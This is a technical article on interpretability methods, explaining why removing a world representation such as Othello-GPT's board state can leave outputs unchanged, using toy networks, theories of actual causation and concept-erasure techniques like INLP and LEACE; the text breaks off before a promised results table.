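# Redundant encodings and self-repair: when removing a world representation leaves a network's output unchanged

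## Why an ablation that changes nothing is ambiguous

In an ablation, a researcher disables part of a neural network while it runs and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the output depended on that part, but an unchanged output does not by itself show that the part was unused. The network may hold the same information in two places, either of which is enough to produce the output (redundant encoding). Later layers may also compensate for the disabled part and restore some of the output, which researchers call self-repair.

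A world representation is activity inside a network that encodes the state of whatever its input describes. For example, a network given only a list of moves in a board game might encode who holds each square. If researchers delete this representation and the network's answers stay the same, the network may never have used it, or something else in the network may have compensated for the loss. Most measurements of self-repair come from language models and concern attention heads and next-word scores rather than world states, so any attempt to decide between these explanations has to rely heavily on evidence from related research.

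### Reading a board out of a transformer

The networks at issue are transformers, the architecture of present-day language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens (pieces of words, or moves in a game) and turns each into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that acts on one position at a time. Neither overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

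x (after the layer) = x (before the layer) + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the sum into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

The residual stream is a sum, so whatever a layer adds stays there until a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, and guessed that they free up space in the stream. The sum can also hold the same fact several times, since one layer can write it along one direction of the vector and another layer along a different direction.

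The standard example for world representations is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained to continue games of Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players place discs on a board of 8 by 8 squares, and each new disc flips the opposing discs that it traps in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. Who holds a square therefore depends on the whole game, not only on who played there. Othello-GPT has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four centre squares start out full). It was trained on the move sequences of 20 million games of random legal moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation cannot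 explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out every game with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree.

Researchers can test whether the network tracks the board by training probes, small classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations, here the state of one square. Linear probes with the classes black, white and empty were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer of their own got the error down to 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the classes to mine, yours and empty, relative to the player whose turn it is. With that change, a linear probe reached 99.4% to 99.6% accuracy in the last three layers they probed. A linear probe amounts to a set of directions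 in the residual stream, so it gives researchers a good idea of which directions to delete when they want to remove the board representation.

Some of that accuracy is possible without computing any flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well one can guess the board using only which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago. That gets about 80% of squares right, where chance is 46%. Garg's linear probe on the released network scored about 99%, covering 92% of the gap between the flip-free guess and perfect accuracy. So the network does compute flips, and a linear probe can read the result.

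### From a readable state to a removed one

An accurate probe for the board doesn't show that anything downstream depends on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names two ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may be detecting a feature that merely correlates with the property, or the later layers may never use the property. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) formalizes the second possibility. In its example, the activations Z at some layer split into two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains a world model, but the rest of the network takes its input only from Z₂. A probe on Z therefore recovers the world state even though the output doesn't depend on Z₁.

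This can happen in ordinary networks. With enough dimensions, as the same three authors point out, some linear map will pick out some simple aspect of the world whether or not the network needs it. Information also stays in the residual stream unless something removes it, so a state that layer 4 has already used can still be decoded at layer 7, where it may no longer matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe on the tokens that cover the objects recovers the count well, yet replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image no longer changes the prediction. In the middle layers, the same replacement flips the prediction, even though a probe recovers little of the count.

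*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of Othello-GPT, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then derives the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues found that this order sometimes fails from about move 30, and more often towards the end of the game. In these cases, the legal moves were correct at an earlier layer than the first one at which the probes got all 64 squares right. They suspect that the network uses a simpler rule on crowded boards, where an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Yet when they edited the board representation in positions after move 30, the predictions still followed the edited board, with 0.112 errors per position compared with 1.988 when they made no edit. The network may therefore have two ways of computing the legal moves, in which case removing one could leave the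 output unchanged.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) made removal the standard test of whether a model uses a property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits that paper with making explicit the distinction between a property being decodable from a model and the model using it. If a model uses a property for a task, deleting the property from its activations should hurt its performance on that task. Elazar and colleagues argue that if deletion does little or no harm, the property is not a significant factor in how the model solves the task.

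Elazar and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. Their procedure trains a linear probe for the property, projects the activations to remove the probe's directions, and repeats this with a fresh probe until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while the random control left it at 89.65%. Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%, compared with 59% for guessing the most common class, yet removing these boundaries left word-prediction accuracy at 94.21% and 94.32%, slightly above the original 94.00%. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at that point, though they allowed that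 an earlier stage might have. The result changed slightly when they masked the words BERT had to predict, as in its training. The same removals then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points.

Their null result is more reliable than most because they removed the property from the representation that feeds the word-prediction step, so no later transformer layers could compensate for the loss. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, deleting the board after layer 4 leaves four more layers that could compensate. Attention heads in those layers can also draw on earlier positions in the sequence, each of which has its own board representation.

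Experiments that edit the board representation rather than remove it hint that this ambiguity affects world states. Li and colleagues made Othello-GPT's predictions follow a board with one altered square (0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 with no edit) by repeating the edit over five layers. They expected a single edit to do little because later layers also draw on board representations that the edit has not touched. In one example, according to the probe, the altered disc was back to its old colour in the next layer. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers for the change to take effect. They offer two hypotheses to explain this, leftover information from earlier layers and self-repair, but do not decide between them.

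### Direct and total effect

Ablation comes in several versions. The researcher may replace a component's activity, or the activity along one direction, with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input (resample ablation). Whatever the replacement, there are two different quantities to measure, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow terms from causal inference to keep them apart. Let y be the output, a the component's normal value and a′ the replacement:

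Total effect = y (a set to a′, everything downstream free to respond) − y (normal run)

Direct effect = y (a set to a′, every other component held at its normal value) − y (normal run)

A plain ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the researcher also freezes the other components, recording their values in the normal run and restoring them while component a is ablated. Direct effects on the logits can be computed without freezing. Once the network's final normalisation factor is fixed, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so multiplying a component's output by the unembedding gives its direct contribution.

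McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts in a language model with 7 billion parameters, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, because later layers counteracted the ablation. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation removes a component's own contribution and also disrupts the input of whatever depends on it. McGrath and colleagues caution against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has a weak effect.

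The direct effect of a world representation on the logits can understate its importance. The board state at layer 4 may affect the logits only through later neurons that take it as input. If a researcher freezes every other component, those neurons are frozen too, and the direct effect comes out near zero however heavily the network relies on the board. For a board state at an earlier token position, the direct effect is exactly zero, because only attention heads carry information between positions and they are also frozen. A better test freezes the suspected substitute and lets the later neurons respond.

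### Four networks with the same null result

Examples simple enough to calculate by hand show how much an ablation that changes nothing leaves unresolved. McGrath and colleagues sketched two such circuits, one where a second term cancels the first and one where a second term appears when the first is missing. The four networks here extend the idea. In each, the state is s = 1, the first copy of the state is a = s, and the output without ablation is y = 3.

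- U (unused): y = 3 by some other route, and a does not enter the formula. So that the further tests have something to act on, let U also contain a second copy b = s that does not enter it either.
- D (duplicate): y = 3·max(a, b), with b = s.
- B (backup): y = 3a + 3b, with b = s − a. The second component is at 0 for as long as a is intact.
- S (suppressor): y = 3 + 3a + n, with n = −3a. The second component writes against a all the time.

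Now suppose we set a to 0. In U, the output stays the same because a has no effect on it by construction. In D, the output is 3·max(0, 1) = 3. In B, the backup b rises from 0 to 1 and adds the 3 that a had contributed. In S, the 3 from a disappears, and so does the −3 from n that cancelled it. The total effect is zero in all four cases, although before the ablation a did nothing in U and produced the entire output in B.

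A stronger or cleverer ablation of a would not help much. Substituting for the second component turns B into y = 3s and S into y = 3, with a gone from both formulas, so no value of a whatever will move either output as long as the second component can respond. (Whether S "uses" a at all is partly a matter of definition.) The tests that do help act on the second component as well:

| Network | Remove a | Remove a with the second component frozen | Remove both | Remove only the second |
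|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (unused) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D (duplicate) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B (backup) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| S (suppressor) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Freezing holds b or n at its value from the normal run. In B that value is 0, so the backup cannot compensate and the output falls to 0. In S it is −3, so the output is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. D's output stays at 3 because its duplicate was already at full strength in the normal run. In these networks a feeds the output directly, so this test also measures the direct effect of removing a, which is 0 in U and D and −3 in B and S.

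Removing both components, a joint ablation, eliminates every source of the output in D and B. In S it removes two contributions that cancel each other, leaving the constant 3. Freezing and joint ablation together identify each network, because their outputs are, in that order, 3 and 3 for U, 3 and 0 for D, 0 and 0 for B, and 0 and 3 for S. Removing only the second component gives another sign of suppression, because the output rises.

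The result in the row for U depends on the second component having no effect on the output. If the researcher had instead picked the route that produces the output, say y = 3r with r = s, removing a and r together would give 0, as in D and B, even though a still has no effect. Removing r alone would also give 0. A joint ablation that destroys the output is therefore poor evidence that a mattered until someone has tried removing the other component by itself.

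The second component is also hard to find. In the intact network B, b has an activation of 0, and removing it doesn't change the output. The only sign of its role is that increasing b would increase the output. If the formula is instead y = 3·max(a, b), still with b = s − a, a small increase in b doesn't change the output either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that in some models, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, output derivative and single-ablation effect, and can be told apart only after the primary components are removed.

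B and S are also easy to confuse if you look only at what an ablation changes. Removing component a raises the contribution of b from 0 to 3 and that of n from −3 to 0, an increase of 3 in both cases. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) complain that earlier work on self-repair in language models has this problem, because a deletion gives only a single point, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that was responding in proportion all along. The contributions before the ablation distinguish the two toy networks, but in a real network they have to be measured separately.

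A fifth explanation, which should be considered before the other four, is that the removal failed. Suppose the network is simply y = 3a, with a bystander b, and the procedure deletes what a linear probe can find, but the next layer can still recover a in some other form. Every test that begins by trying to remove a then gives 3, and so does removing b, so the row is 3, 3, 3, 3, the same as for U. Only inspecting the ablated activations can distinguish a failed removal from an unused representation, because the table entries are identical.

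D is probably what most people picture when they hear that a network is redundant, but two copies alone do not hide the loss of one. D hides it because its reader saturates, so when one copy is at full strength, the other adds nothing. If the reader instead added the copies, as in y = 1.5a + 1.5b, removing a would halve the output to 1.5. Neurons and attention heads in a transformer start from weighted sums of the residual stream, so they add the copies by default, and something after the sum has to hide the loss. Neurons that cancel each other above a threshold could do this, as could an attention pattern that is already close to all-or-nothing.

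The researcher's metric can also hide an ablation's effect. The common score for Othello-GPT takes the N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves, and counts how many are illegal. A legal move's logit can fall substantially while the move stays in the top N, and the score then doesn't change. If redundant copies of a representation each add to the logit, removing one copy would lower that logit even when the score stays the same.

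## Deciding what "used" means before testing

Someone who claims that a network uses a representation may mean any of four things:

- The representation carries the information. One could read the state of the world from its activity.
- It contributes on the unmodified run. Part of what produces the output comes from it.
- The output depends on it. Without it the output would be different, even with every other component free to respond.
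- It would take over. If some other component failed, this one would supply what was missing.

An ablation that changes nothing counts against dependence and leaves the other three claims open.

Each claim needs its own test. A probe shows only that the representation carries the information. A plain ablation measures the total effect of removing the representation, so it tests dependence. To test for a contribution on the unmodified run, the researcher has to freeze whatever might respond to the ablation. To test whether one component would take over from a second, the researcher has to remove the second one first. Gong and colleagues caution that a score taken only after this removal mixes components that already mattered with ones that the removal made important, so they measure how much a component's importance grows.

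A component can pass the last test and fail the other three, as the dormant backup b in toy network B does.

The table applies the four tests to the toy networks. In each network, a is the first copy of the state, and the second component is a bystander (U), a duplicate (D), a dormant backup (B) or a suppressor (S).

| Claim | Test | U | D | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a carries the state | Probe a | yes | yes | yes | yes |
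| a contributes on the unmodified run | Remove a with the second component frozen | no | no | yes | yes |
| The output depends on a | Remove a | no | no | no | no |
| The second component would take over from a | Remove a, then the second component as well | no | yes | yes | no |

Two entries in the row for contribution look wrong. In D, neither copy passes the test, although together they produce the entire output. In S, a passes the test, although the network gives the same output without it. Philosophers of causation have argued about cases like these for decades.

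### Causes that make no difference

In *Causation* (1973), Lewis based a theory of causation on counterfactual dependence. An event e depends on an event c if e would not have happened without c. Lewis took dependence to be sufficient for causation but not necessary, because in cases of preemption one event causes an outcome that another would otherwise have caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example with the same structure as Network B. Two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other holds fire on seeing the trigger pulled. The death depends on neither assassin, because without either one, the other would have killed him, but only the one who fired caused it.

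Lewis solved this by looking for a chain of dependence. The bullet in flight depends on the first assassin's aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has stood down. The equivalent in a network is to ablate at a later point in the computation. Suppose component a passes its value on to another component, d, after b has already taken its input. Removing d then leaves b at 0 and the output falls, although removing a left the output unchanged.

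This fails if the backup can still respond until the outcome occurs. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, or if her rock had been removed at any point in its flight, so the shattering never depends on her rock. The method also fails for Network B as written, because a feeds the output directly, with no intermediate step to remove.

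Network D is a case of symmetric overdetermination, where two causes are each sufficient for the effect and neither preempts the other. Lewis declined to discuss such cases because "I lack firm naive opinions about them". A researcher who finds two full copies of a board therefore can't rely on his counterfactual theory, the best known, to decide whether the network uses either copy.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition, step by step

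Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles both cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. It describes a system by variables and equations, much as the toy networks do, and asks about one particular run. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

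1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, such that φ fails when X changes to some other value x′ while W stays at w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions.

If X contains several variables, each of them is part of a cause. In the bottle example, W contains the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw was a cause. There is no fact about what actually happened that we could hold fixed to show the same for Billy's throw.

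The second condition is the freezing test, but with a free choice of W, the set of components to freeze. If W is empty, the test is a plain ablation, and if W contains every other component, it measures the direct effect. The test best suited to a world representation falls between these and freezes only the suspected backup.

To apply the definition to the toy networks, let the outcome be that y is at least 3, and let the only permitted change be setting a component to 0.

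- In U, a is not a cause or part of one, because no choice of W makes the output respond to it.
- In B, hold b at its actual value of 0 and remove a. The output falls to 0, so a is a cause. The backup b is not, since it was at 0 already.
- In D, removing a leaves 3 whether or not b is frozen, and the same holds for b. Removing both gives 0. The pair is a cause, and each copy is part of it.
- In S, hold n at −3 and remove a. The output falls to 0, so a is a cause, although a plain ablation of a never changes the output.

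The definition still excludes some variables as causes. In a loan example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), changing the applicant's gender alone does not reverse a refusal, but changing it while holding an intermediate variable, a failed check, at its actual value does. Changing her credit score does not reverse the refusal, whichever variables are held fixed. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) also adopts the modified definition, partly because it avoids known problems with preemption.

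But the verdict can change with the choice of variables. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) describes two logically equivalent models of a doorbell, one with an extra intermediate variable, that disagree about what caused a fault. The same problem arises in network D, whose formula 3·max(a, b) equals 3a + 3r, where r = max(0, b − a) could be the activation of a single neuron. On the normal run r is 0. If the researcher freezes r and removes a, the output falls to 0, so a counts as a cause by itself and b as a backup. If the function is instead written as 3b + 3·max(0, a − b), the same test with a and b swapped makes b the cause. So whether two copies are duplicates or one backs up the other may depend on how later neurons combine them, and a researcher who works only with directions in the residual stream won't see this.

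Finding a suitable W is also hard. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Othello-GPT's 64 attention heads alone allow 2⁶⁴ choices of W, about 18 quintillion. Since any one of them could establish a cause, a few failed guesses are only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Is a suppressed copy a cause?

Halpern discusses an example with the same structure as network S. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under the definition. Halpern concedes that this seems unreasonable, since the antidote only neutralises a threat that it brought about.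 Similarly, in network S, a only makes up for a subtraction that it triggers.

Halpern's remedy disregards situations that are less normal than what actually happened, such as the assassin adding poison without the antidote. One could call a combination of activations normal if the network produces it on some input. No input to S gives a = 0 with n = −3, so a would no longer count as a cause. In B, a = 0 and b = 0 occur together whenever s = 0, so a would still count as a cause. But this works only if the comparison leaves out s, because B never produces a = b = 0 when s = 1. A strict rule of this kind would disqualify almost any ablation.

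Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that counterfactual theories solve preemption and overdetermination with a strategy that goes wrong in other cases, including one of double prevention, where one event prevents something that would itself have prevented the outcome. They offer a different analysis. The dispute goes back at least to 2007, when the philosopher Ned Hall criticised accounts based on structural equations and proposed a rival. Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, replied with counterexamples to Hall's proposal.

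There is also a case for accepting the verdict. Suppose the suppressor cancels only 90% of what a writes, so that n = −2.7a. The output is then 3.3, and removing a lowers it to 3, which an ordinary ablation would detect. Nothing about a changes when the cancellation becomes complete, so it would be strange if a stopped being a cause at that point.

Lewis defended a similar verdict about an example of Hall's. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the duck and the duck saved the hiker, so on Lewis's theory the boulder is a cause of the hiker's survival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis replied that people who find this absurd confuse what boulders generally do with what this one did. In S, the chain on Lewis's theory runs from a to n, and from n to the output staying at 3 instead of rising to 6. Halpern's definition also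 counts a as a cause, but of the output not falling to 0.

It seems better to describe a world representation's specific effects than to decide whether it is used by asking whether it is a "cause". For example, "the board representation adds 3 to this logit and a later component subtracts 3" describes both what happens on the unmodified run and what an ablation would do, which "the network uses the board" doesn't distinguish.

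### How interpretability researchers pose the question

McGrath and colleagues encountered this problem when they found later layers compensating for ablated ones. They ask whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after the ablation, and suggest using actual causality to approach this question. If the compensation works as in network B, then under the modified definition the responsible component is the layer that was active in the intact network.

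Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ask whether a component with a high direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Under the four claims it can be both, because it can contribute to the output without the output depending on it. They think this causes limited trouble in practice, because self-repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones still stand out. But they allow that repair can be complete on narrow distributions, and Othello-GPT's entire training distribution is one narrow task. Their evidence also comes from attention heads in language models, so their conclusion may not apply to Othello-GPT. They also warn that ablations can produce internal states that no input would, and that some apparent repair may be a side effect of this, so a component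 that takes over after an ablation need not be there for that purpose.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), the most direct treatment, argues that interpretability research has adopted the counterfactual theory of causation without accounting for its known problems. In networks like D, a search that ablates one component at a time misses both copies. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and considers them easier to find, because ablating the primary component reveals that component and a second ablation then reveals the backup. This works only if the repair is incomplete. In network B, the first ablation doesn't change the output, so nothing prompts a second.

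Because networks are continuous, even a redundant component should arguably leave some trace. Mueller answers that researchers usually keep only effects above a threshold, which makes the test yes-or-no again. Mueller also argues that missing a few components matters, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the misses toward those kinds. A board state that is present at many token positions is a plausible example. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown symmetric overdetermination in a large language model, and that components with the same effect usually add up, so each can still be detected.

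Mueller also argues that an output can depend on a neuron, and that neuron on the board, without the output depending on the board. An earlier study had mapped how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. One feature in the map responded to ordered sequences but had no inputs, because the study kept only components that affected the output. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead, he found a chain of features leading to it, from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number sequences to detectors of increasing sequences. The same approach would suit a world representation. After removing the board, researchers could measure the neurons that might take it as input as well as the predicted moves.

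Mueller leaves open how far this applies to projecting a concept out of the activations, the usual way to remove a world representation. Changing a single layer could still miss a preempted cause later in the network, unless that layer is a bottleneck and the researcher modifies the whole vector. Projection doesn't meet that condition because it deletes only a few directions.

One remedy Mueller recommends is to inject activity as well as ablate it. In the toy networks, setting a to 1 on an input with s = 0 raises the output of D from 0 to 3 and leaves the outputs of U, B and S unchanged. Injection can therefore reveal that later layers are able to use a duplicate, even if the researcher doesn't know where the other copy is. *Skill Path* (2024) addresses Mueller's two problems by intervening on all paths at once. That would expose the pair in D, but it would not show which of the removed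 paths had mattered.

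## Checking that the state was removed where the ablation was made

After an ablation that changes nothing, the first thing to rule out is a failed removal, which only the ablated activations can reveal. The usual check is to train a new probe on them:

1. Run the network on many inputs with the ablation in place, and record the activations at the layer and token position where it acts.
2. Train a new probe on those activations from scratch, with the same labels as before.
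3. Score it on inputs that played no part in fitting either the probe or the ablation.
4. Compare the score with that of always guessing the most common class.

If the new probe predicts the state more accurately than the constant guess does, the removal was incomplete, so the unchanged output is weak evidence about whether the network uses the state.

The old probe can't show whether the ablation removed the state. The ablation deletes exactly the directions the probe uses, so the probe fails whether or not the state survives elsewhere. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes the related point that if an edit shrinks some directions without deleting them, a newly trained linear probe can undo the shrinking by scaling up its weights, so the property stays about as predictable as it was.

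One could object that a new probe is too strict, since the later layers of the network have fixed weights and can't retrain themselves on ablated activations. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, therefore trained their checking probes on unmodified activations and then applied them to modified ones. For a property with k possible values, they measure how complete a removal is by

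completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · (distance between the probe's prediction and a uniform guess)

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the removal procedure from the amnesic probing experiments, scored only 0.33 at removing the grammatical number of a sentence's subject from BERT's final layer. Since number has two possible values, singular or plural, this score means the probe still gave one of them a probability of about 83% on average.

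But this measure penalises a confident wrong answer as much as a confident right one, so a low score doesn't show that the information survived. Canby and colleagues suspect that the probes fail because no real sentence has a subject without a number, so nothing in their training resembles the ablated activations. A variant that uses INLP's classifiers to push activations towards the opposite number, instead of deleting the number, scored 1.0. To explain a null result, the new probe seems the better first check. If it fails, later layers, whose weights are fixed, probably can't recover the state linearly either. Those layers may still not use the state even if the probe finds it.

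### Three ways to delete a linear representation

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP. Each round of INLP trains a linear classifier with weight matrix C, then projects the activations onto the nullspace of C, the set of vectors x for which Cx = 0. The next round starts from the projected activations.

One round is often not enough, because several directions may each predict part of the property. This happens even in two dimensions. Suppose that s is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that two coordinates both equal s plus independent Gaussian noise:

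x₁ = s + noise of variance 1

x₂ = s + noise of variance 4

The best linear probe weights each coordinate by the inverse of its noise variance, so it points along (4, 1). Its score, 4x₁ + x₂, has mean 5s and standard deviation √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.47. The sign of the score therefore matches s with probability Φ(5/4.47) ≈ 87%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Projecting out (4, 1) leaves only the perpendicular direction (1, −4), and x₁ − 4x₂ has mean −3s and standard deviation √(1 + 64) ≈ 8.06. A new probe on this value is right with probability Φ(3/8.06), or about 64%. The original probe gave x₂ little weight because x₂ is noisy, but x₂ carries s at full strength. A later neuron that takes only x₂ as input would still receive 12/17 of the signal after the projection, about 71%. A second round of INLP would remove the remaining signal, but it would also remove everything else, because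 this example has only two dimensions.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection as a replacement that doesn't need a classifier. Mean projection averages the activations of each class and projects out the difference between the averages. In the example, the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the direction to delete is (1, 1). The remaining activations depend only on x₁ − x₂, in which s cancels, so a new probe gets 50% accuracy.

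Mean projection needs n − 1 directions for n classes. Removing gender from word vectors, a standard task, took one mean projection, compared with 10 to 15 projections for INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute the difference to INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, which sets its boundary by the points closest to the other class and largely ignores where most of each class lies. However, a few outliers can pull a class's mean away from most of its points.

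*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation, which is why class means are the right target. Equal means are sufficient because, for any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that most probes minimise, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation. If all classes share one mean, the probe's output there is the same for every class, so the probe can't beat the best constant guess.

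Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

E[X] is the mean activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the labels. The formula centres an activation, whitens it, picks out the part that covaries with the labels, returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it from the original activation.

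For the two coordinates, this works out to

r(x) = x − (1, 1) · (4x₁ + x₂)/5

LEACE estimates s with the best probe, (4, 1), and subtracts the estimate along the difference in means, (1, 1). The edited activations again depend only on x₁ − x₂, so a new probe gets 50% accuracy. The mean squared change to the activations is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for mean projection.

### What the linear guarantee leaves out

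The theorem covers only linear probes that minimise a convex loss, which neurons are not. For example, a coordinate might always be 0 for class A, while for class B it is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both class means are 0, so if the classes are equally common, LEACE and mean projection would leave the coordinate untouched, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy would learn nothing from it. But a neuron could classify 95% of cases correctly by applying a threshold at −0.5.

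Real activations keep nonlinear remnants too. In the word vectors, INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but Ravfogel and colleagues could still recover gender 85.0% of the time with a network that had one hidden layer. After mean projection, such a network recovered it 81.6% of the time. Training a small nonlinear probe on the ablated activations is therefore a useful additional check. The case for a successful removal is much stronger if the probe fails, but a success is harder to interpret because a newly trained network may use combinations that the model's own later layers never compute.

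Othello-GPT gives a more practical example of what linear removal can miss. Suppose a researcher labels squares as black, white or empty, and uses LEACE to delete the linear information about those labels. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a black disc belongs to each in roughly half of all positions. The mean activations for black and white are therefore presumably close together already, so LEACE would delete little beyond whether the square is empty. A new linear probe trained on the same labels would fail to tell black from white, which would appear to confirm the removal. But a probe trained on "mine" and "yours" could still decode which player owned each disc.

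A property can also be undetectable across a whole dataset but detectable within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might be unpredictable across a set of biographies but still predictable within the biographies of nurses. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports the same problem, finding that a low overall score for a linear probe did not generally mean a low score within each class of the task. For Othello-GPT, it would make sense to test early and late positions separately, because there are signs that the network relies on a simpler rule once the board is crowded.

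Some methods target nonlinear information directly. For example, *MANCE* (2026) describes IGBP, which repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the activations towards its decision boundary. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the property became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, which suggests that thorough removal also removes other information.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that a version of LEACE that also removes quadratic information can add higher-order information about the classes in image data. Some classifiers trained on the edited data learned slowly at first but, because of this added information, ended with a lower loss than classifiers trained on the original data. Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general solution exists. In the worst case, a network could encode a property cryptographically, and removing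 the property would probably be at least as hard as decoding it.

### Removing too much

Deleting more directions is the obvious response if a new probe can still decode the state, but this may change the output by damaging something else.

Elazar and colleagues introduced their random-direction control for this reason, and their 2020 results showed that deleting many directions can greatly reduce accuracy even when the directions are random. INLP deleted 585 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations to remove fine-grained part-of-speech tags. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 12.31%, but deleting 585 random directions also lowered it to 56.47%. For dependency labels, which mark each word's grammatical role, INLP deleted 738 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.05%, compared with 12.31% after deleting 738 random directions.

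A further control gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains its last step. If the model had lost only the labels, its accuracy should recover. Accuracy returned to 92.68% for the fine-grained tags but only to 73.78% for the dependency labels, so INLP had evidently deleted other information that the model needed when it removed the dependency labels.

Belrose and colleagues reran the experiment on coarse part-of-speech tags in 2023, removing the tags from one layer of BERT at a time. After 20 rounds of INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags better than a constant guess, even though INLP had reduced the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions in which they vary) by 360. LEACE reduced it by 17. INLP had its largest effect on word prediction at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. The peak at layer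 6 was therefore probably caused by INLP removing other information along with the tags, and a researcher with only the INLP results would have picked the wrong layer as the one where the tags matter.

A method can meet the linear guarantee and still cause such damage. Belrose and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model. Using LEACE for the deletion raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while using spectral attribute removal, an earlier method with the same guarantee, raised it to 3.24. Random deletions left the loss at 0.69.

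Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, put all three methods through the full set of controls. These are their results for fine-grained tags in BERT, where always guessing the most common tag is right 13.22% of the time:

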